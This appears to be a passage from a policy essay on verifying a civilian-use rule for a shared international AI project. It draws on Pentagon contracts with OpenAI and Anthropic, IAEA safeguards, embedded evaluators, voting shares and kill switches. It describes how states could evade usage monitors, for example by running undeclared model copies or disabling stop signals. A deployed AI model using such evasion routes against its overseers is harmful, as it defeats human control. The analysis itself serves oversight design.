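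On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced additions to the contract. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

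A monitor could easily apply the added exclusion of the NSA, because it depends on who the user is. The added surveillance ban would be harder to apply, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make it depend on intent. A classifier cannot determine from a request to match names with phone records whether the analyst knew the people were American.

In a leaked memo to his staff, written the day Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon, Amodei dismissed the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His opinion and OpenAI's claim both deserve some skepticism, because he was a rival who had just lost the business and OpenAI was defending a contract it had just won. OpenAI did have a point when it wrote that some competitors had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which fits what Lin found about Claude Gov.

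No public evidence appears to settle the matter. OpenAI's announcement does not cover what its classifiers can read on classified networks, who reviews flags, how often flags are wrong, or what a cleared employee may tell colleagues without clearance. Everyone who reviews flags will need a clearance, and if violations are rare, most flags will be false alarms.

### How suspected breaches came to light

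| | Microsoft and the Israeli military | Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ran the service** | Microsoft, in its own data centres | The Pentagon, contractors and cloud providers | A cloud service with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| **What the supplier could see** | Storage volumes and business records, but not content, which it had promised not to open | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account |
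| **How a suspected breach came to light** | Journalists, leaked documents and insiders | No known breach; an executive questioned one operation | No publicly known breach |
| **What followed** | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit, which had already moved its data | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk and replaced it | The two sides added limits on surveillance within days |

There is no public evidence that a classifier detected anything in any of these cases. People supplied the information that led to action against Unit 8200, which supports the proposals for whistleblower programmes and interviews alongside technical checks. They could also explain what the recordings were for, which Microsoft could not have learned from its invoices.

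These three cases don't show that classifiers fail on military customers. Anthropic's classifiers had no power to act and reported to nobody at the company, and Microsoft chose not to examine content at all. OpenAI's classifiers may have caught violations that the public will never hear about, since both the requests and the response would be secret. A breach that a supplier and an army settle quietly leaves no court record or leaked documents, so three public cases cannot give a detection rate or show which kind of monitor works best.

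A shared project could avoid Microsoft's difficulty by making inspection a condition of access from the start, so that it never promises customers privacy. But Microsoft made that promise because customers want it, and a transport ministry with bridge tables to protect would want it too.

### What the governments would accept

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and accepted OpenAI's on the same day, although the two lists overlap. One explanation is that it objects less to monitoring than to a supplier having the power to refuse a use. Hegseth said at the February meeting that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and Michael complained that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a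 red line.

The other explanation is that OpenAI's limits barely restrict the Pentagon. If the contract mostly forbids what the law and the department's own policy already forbid, agreeing to it is easy. A civilian-use rule would forbid many lawful uses, so the Pentagon's consent to OpenAI's classifiers is weak evidence that it would consent to a monitor for such a rule. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier had blocked something the Pentagon strongly wanted to do and the Pentagon had left it in place. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon has reported such a case.

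Under the appeals court majority's reading of the law, OpenAI could also be a supply-chain risk. It can update its classifiers while the service is running, which gives it more power to deny a function than Anthropic ever had over an installed copy of Claude. The Secretary has not chosen to apply the label to OpenAI so far, but the company's reliance on that official's goodwill limits its independence as a monitor.

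Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist inspection because of what inspectors might learn. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that states also fear that whoever monitors a system can switch it off. Michael's memorandum contained little about secrets leaking to the company and a lot about Claude failing in the middle of a war.

Engineers could address that fear by separating the detection of violations from the power to block requests. The inspection procedure built on coded transcripts and random checks can reveal a violation afterwards, but it can't stop the model from answering. Claude Gov's risk scores worked the same way, except that only the customer could see them. A shared project could send similar scores to a sealed facility and give the monitor no power to block requests. A violation could then succeed before anybody noticed it, which would be hard to accept for a request about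 a biological weapon.

MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to shut-off switches. The Pentagon blacklisted a company over a switch that the company did not have. If the Pentagon's own work depended on the shared model, it would probably object much more strongly to a real switch that eight foreign governments could use.

All the customers in these cases were military or intelligence bodies that wanted AI for their central tasks, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a transport ministry would react to a monitor. A government that kept to a civilian-use rule would have no troops relying on the shared model, so it would have less reason to fear an interruption, although its hospitals and railways might rely on the model heavily.

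Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act may matter more for a shared project than the label does, because it shows he was prepared to consider forcing a supplier to provide its model without the restrictions it had set. Half of the data centres in MacAskill's plan would be in the United States, where an official could try the same thing with the project's monitor unless the treaty prevented it. A company in that position can go to court, as Anthropic did, but the first court took six months to issue a final ruling, and the second then decided the other way.

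## Who would judge a violation and what would follow

American courts ruled on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The governments in a shared project have no court with authority over them, so they would have to agree beforehand on who investigates a suspected violation, who rules on it and what the penalty is. Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for checking a peaceful-use pledge.

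### What nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA's statute is meant to keep the agency's assistance from furthering "any military purpose", a restriction about as broad as a civilian-use rule. Most inspections now rest on a narrower pledge. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under these agreements, inspectors verify only that nobody diverts material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

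Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the inspectors check them with measurements of their own. For each part of a plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and report the result with its margin of error. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and has 517 at the end, 3 kilograms are missing.

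The IAEA judges such a gap against two goals. The quantity goal for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. The timeliness goal is about a month for separated plutonium, because a state could make a weapon from it in weeks, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to turn into a weapon.

Inspectors don't have to prove intent. The template's stated objective includes detecting diversion "for purposes unknown", and the agency's Board of Governors can act on a finding that inspectors are "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. The Board can therefore act against a state that can't account for 8 kilograms, even if nobody finds a bomb.

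Nuclear material can also leave safeguards lawfully for military use. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prohibit non-explosive military uses, so the negotiators wrote a procedure for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017), the procedure was meant to accommodate submarine reactors. The state tells the IAEA how much material it is withdrawing and promises not to make nuclear explosives with it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangements, but it must not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it as part of that agreement.

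Nuclear-armed states withhold even more from inspectors. Britain accepts safeguards on civil material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2024). So the most developed inspection system in the world is not meant to show that a state makes no military use of nuclear technology.

### What inspectors could count for AI

Chips are better to count than copies of the model, because someone can steal a model without any copy going missing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors could compare that total with the declared work.

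The margin of error is the problem, because even accounting for the work to within 1 per cent might leave 72,000 chip-hours missing. If one chip can produce an answer every five seconds, that would be enough for about 52 million answers, far more than an army's planners would need in a month.

No number of answers could serve as a threshold like the 8 kilograms either, because a single answer about a software flaw might matter more than a million about fuel. Detecting misuse in time would be just as hard, since an officer can use an answer as soon as it arrives, long before an inspector reads the transcript.

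Logged requests are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because they can be checked against declared records. If a gateway records a hash of everything that leaves the data centre, each hash should match a declared transcript. The members could adopt the IAEA's rule and treat an unexplained mismatch as a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what the unmatched traffic was for.

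The comparison with nuclear material accounting fails for traffic that the state does declare. Plutonium in a civilian store cannot also be in a bomb, but the general staff can copy a declared freight plan without creating a discrepancy in the records.

### From a flag to a finding

Suppose the classifier flags the transport ministry's request for a route to the eastern border that can bear sixty tonnes. To judge whether the request is military, a human reviewer needs to see the requests before and after it, the ministry's registered work and the dates of any army exercises. The ministry may want to keep any of these secret. It would make sense to let an AI inspector read the full log first, and to ask the ministry to release passages to the reviewer only if the inspector can't tell whether the request is military.

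The ministry then replies. Under the IAEA template, the Board must give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, although the Board can also demand urgent action without waiting for a dispute to be settled. The ministry might name a crane company and produce a haulage contract. A ministry that was cheating carefully would also have one, so the contract is weak evidence unless inspectors can check it against other sources. They could call the company or ask whether anyone saw a crane on the road.

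The reviewers should be able to return three verdicts: the use was permitted, it broke the rule, or they could not tell. The third will be common, and the treaty has to specify what follows from it. If nothing follows, a state can always avoid being found in violation by withholding the context, but treating the verdict as guilt would punish an honest ministry for protecting its bridge tables. As a middle course, the treaty could restrict the account concerned until the ministry supplied more evidence, and treat repeated refusals as a breach.

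Someone also has to hear appeals. Under the IAEA template, most disputes go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third chosen by those two. The Board's findings that it could not verify compliance are exempt, so a state can't use arbitration to delay the most important kind of finding.

If the IAEA's Board finds that a state has violated its obligations, the agency's statute lets the Board call on the state to correct the violation and lets it report the violation to the UN Security Council. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for materials back and suspend the state's membership rights. This can be slow. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. A shared project might replace its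 base model several times in that period.

### Who the inspectors would work for

Having the project's own staff judge violations would be the quickest option to set up, because they already run the monitor and hold the logs. But they would be investigating the governments that pay them, and they might lose their budget if they ruled against a large shareholder.

A separate agency would be more independent. To get states to accept the IAEA, however, its powers had to be limited. A state may object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose another, though its Board can take up repeated refusals. Inspectors may have to examine sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking it away, and the agency may publish what it learns only in summaries that the states concerned have approved. An agency for AI would have to make similar promises. It would also need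 engineers who understand the latest models, most of whom work for the companies that build them.

Members could also inspect one another. They would have strong reasons to be thorough, and no member would have to trust an official it hadn't chosen. But they would also be tempted to spy, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, and to overlook an ally's violations or accuse a rival unfairly. Rival inspectors would be most useful for confirming that the equipment works, because each side can check the same facts in that case. A separate agency looks better for judging disputed requests.

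### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies began a small-scale version of resident inspection in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

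METR's first results show how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know about the redactions because METR had kept the right to disclose them. In an earlier exercise at four companies, covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions made no important difference except where the report noted one. When evaluators get deeper access, they see more evidence that the host could withhold from the public.

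The arrangement does allow disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An inspector of a shared project would need at least that much freedom to contradict its host.

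OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication. The assessors' stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

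Resident inspectors could help check compliance with a civilian-use rule by looking in the data centre for machines that run the shared model without sending data to the monitor. Remote inspectors can't easily do this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model.

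These evaluators study a company's models and safety practices, though, not what its customers do. Customers' requests would be the main evidence under a civilian-use rule, but Anthropic may redact customer data, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

The other weakness is a lack of independence. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last problem is the most serious for a treaty, because a host government must not be able to expel inspectors, just as a bank can't expel its examiners. The treaty could make expelling an inspector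 a breach. It could also give inspectors METR's right to comment on redactions, so that they could tell members that a state had withheld evidence even if they couldn't reveal the evidence itself.

### The vote

In MacAskill's 2026 plan, members vote on enforcement according to their equity. The United States holds 52 per cent, and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is for countries that have stayed within the project's limit on training, and 23 per cent is for later buyers. The draft treaty classes enforcement as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the vote share.

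If the United States broke the rule, the other members together could cast at most 48 per cent of the votes, so they could never act against it. If another state broke the rule, the United States and all eight other founders would have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than the two-thirds they need. But an accused founder would presumably vote against its own punishment. If the eight hold equal shares, the United States and the remaining seven would then have 65.1 per cent and would need about 1.5 points from other countries.

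Companies can buy equity but can't vote. The draft treaty doesn't settle whether two thirds means two thirds of all equity or of the equity that carries votes, and under the second reading the totals change a lot:

| Equity that carries votes | United States | Everyone else | United States and other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points, if governments hold them all | 52% | 48% | 67% |
| 77 points, if companies buy all 23 on sale | 67.5% | 32.5% | 87% |
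| 67 points, if only founders vote | 77.6% | 22.4% | 100% |

In the lower two rows, the United States could punish any other member without any ally's support. The 77-point case might also apply early in the project, because the 23 points would be sold in stages under the plan.

The main text of Forethought's plan, unlike the draft treaty, would also require two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, however many votes it had. That would protect an ally from an unfair accusation, but it would not help the allies act against the United States.

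Intelsat's members capped the American vote at 40 per cent in 1973, according to Forethought, but the same cap in a shared project would leave the other members with 60 per cent, still too little to convict the United States. The members could instead exclude the accused state's votes. Without the American votes, 48 points would remain and 32 would be enough to convict. The later buyers and the countries in good standing hold 33 between them, so if governments owned all of those shares, they could convict the United States without the support of any founder. The founders' safeguard would prevent that, but Washington would probably still refuse to sign.

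Control of the monitor may matter as much as the final vote. The draft's list of major decisions does not include appointing inspectors, setting their budget or choosing the classifier's threshold. Decisions not on the list need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself, so it could decide how hard the project looks for violations, including its own. MacAskill defends the American majority as a concession needed to get the United States to join, and he may well be right. But the other members could then verify American compliance only as far as the United States let them, and could not punish a violation if they found one.

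### Penalties and guaranteed access

The draft treaty is clearest about penalties for outsiders. Countries not in good standing lose their share of the profits, access to the models and all AI-related trade. They also lose the project's commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, a loss that would frighten a state that already distrusts the project. The conditions for good standing cover large training runs and aggression against members but don't mention military use of the shared models.

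The draft has no scale of penalties for members. The project could close one account, cut a ministry's quota, withhold profits, stop sales of leading chips or suspend a state's vote. Smaller penalties are easier to vote for and do less damage if imposed by mistake.

Members will also want a guarantee that the service continues, because a government won't run hospitals and railways on a model that its partners can withdraw over one disputed request. The project could promise a minimum level of civilian service during any investigation, and perhaps after a finding of violation, but each such promise reduces what a member stands to lose by cheating.

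The made-up example from Coe and Vaynman's model gives an idea of the cost. There, the deal was worth 10 to each side, the temptation to cheat was 4, and the deal held if monitoring caught at least a third of failed attempts. Suppose guaranteed access lets a cheat keep half the value, so that it loses 5 instead of 10. The condition becomes

[0.1 + 0.9τ] × 5 ≥ 4

and τ, the chance of detection, has to be at least 78 per cent. A fifty-fifty chance that the members fail to agree on any penalty has the same effect. If a cheat expects to lose less than 4, even perfect detection won't deter it.

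### Kill switches

The kill switches MacAskill proposes, like the split weights, are mainly meant to guard against an American takeover. A working switch would stop the machines from training models or answering requests. It could not take back a freight plan that the army already had, or disable copies of the weights elsewhere.

A host that meant to seize a data centre would start by disabling the shutdown switch. If the switch works by sending a stop signal, soldiers only have to unplug the cable that carries it. A safer design makes the chips stop unless they receive a new signed permit at regular intervals, such as every day, so that cutting the cable shuts them down. The circuit that checks the permit has to be inside a tamper-resistant chip, or the host's engineers will bypass it. With daily permits, an ordinary network failure lasting more than a day would also leave every hospital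 that uses the model without it.

Every founder, including the United States, would have access to the switches. If the United States disabled the switches on its own soil, it would keep half of the project's computing and could still turn off the other half. The members could prevent this by requiring any state to get the agreement of several others before turning off data centres abroad.

Requiring several states to agree would also reduce the danger of misuse. The plan does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If each of nine leaders had a 2 per cent chance per year of pulling the switch in anger, by mistake or after a hack, the chance that at least one would do so is about 17 per cent a year. If any three had to act together, and their errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent. A real crisis would alarm several leaders at once, so the true figure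 would be higher. However, under a three-key rule, a host could block the switch by winning over six of the other eight founders.

The members could reserve kill switches for the seizure of a data centre or loss of control over a model, and not use them to enforce a civilian-use rule. A suspected military request would lead at most to the suspension of an account. A government is more likely to accept a kill switch if its partners can't use it over a suspected military request, such as one for help with a freight plan.

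### Whistleblowers

Besides the purpose of a request, insiders can reveal the location of an undeclared machine, which a monitor can't supply either.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 50 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report is about 39 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. With five people, it is about 5 per cent in the first year and 22 per cent over five years. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is optimistic for a military unit that selects its members for loyalty. A programme that routinely plans supply lines with the shared model would involve many clerks and drivers, while a small team looking for software flaws might keep the secret for years.

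A treaty could make whistleblowing more likely by giving every member's staff a confidential channel to the inspecting body and offering asylum and money to those who use it. The inspecting body could also interview staff regularly, so that whistleblowers don't stand out. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, but an army officer who shared information that freely with inspectors could go to prison.

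Since informants can be unreliable, the inspecting body should treat a report as a lead to investigate. With a date and an account name, it could find the relevant transcripts. An address would give it grounds to request access to the building, and if it got in, a lineage test could show whether the model there was derived from the shared one.
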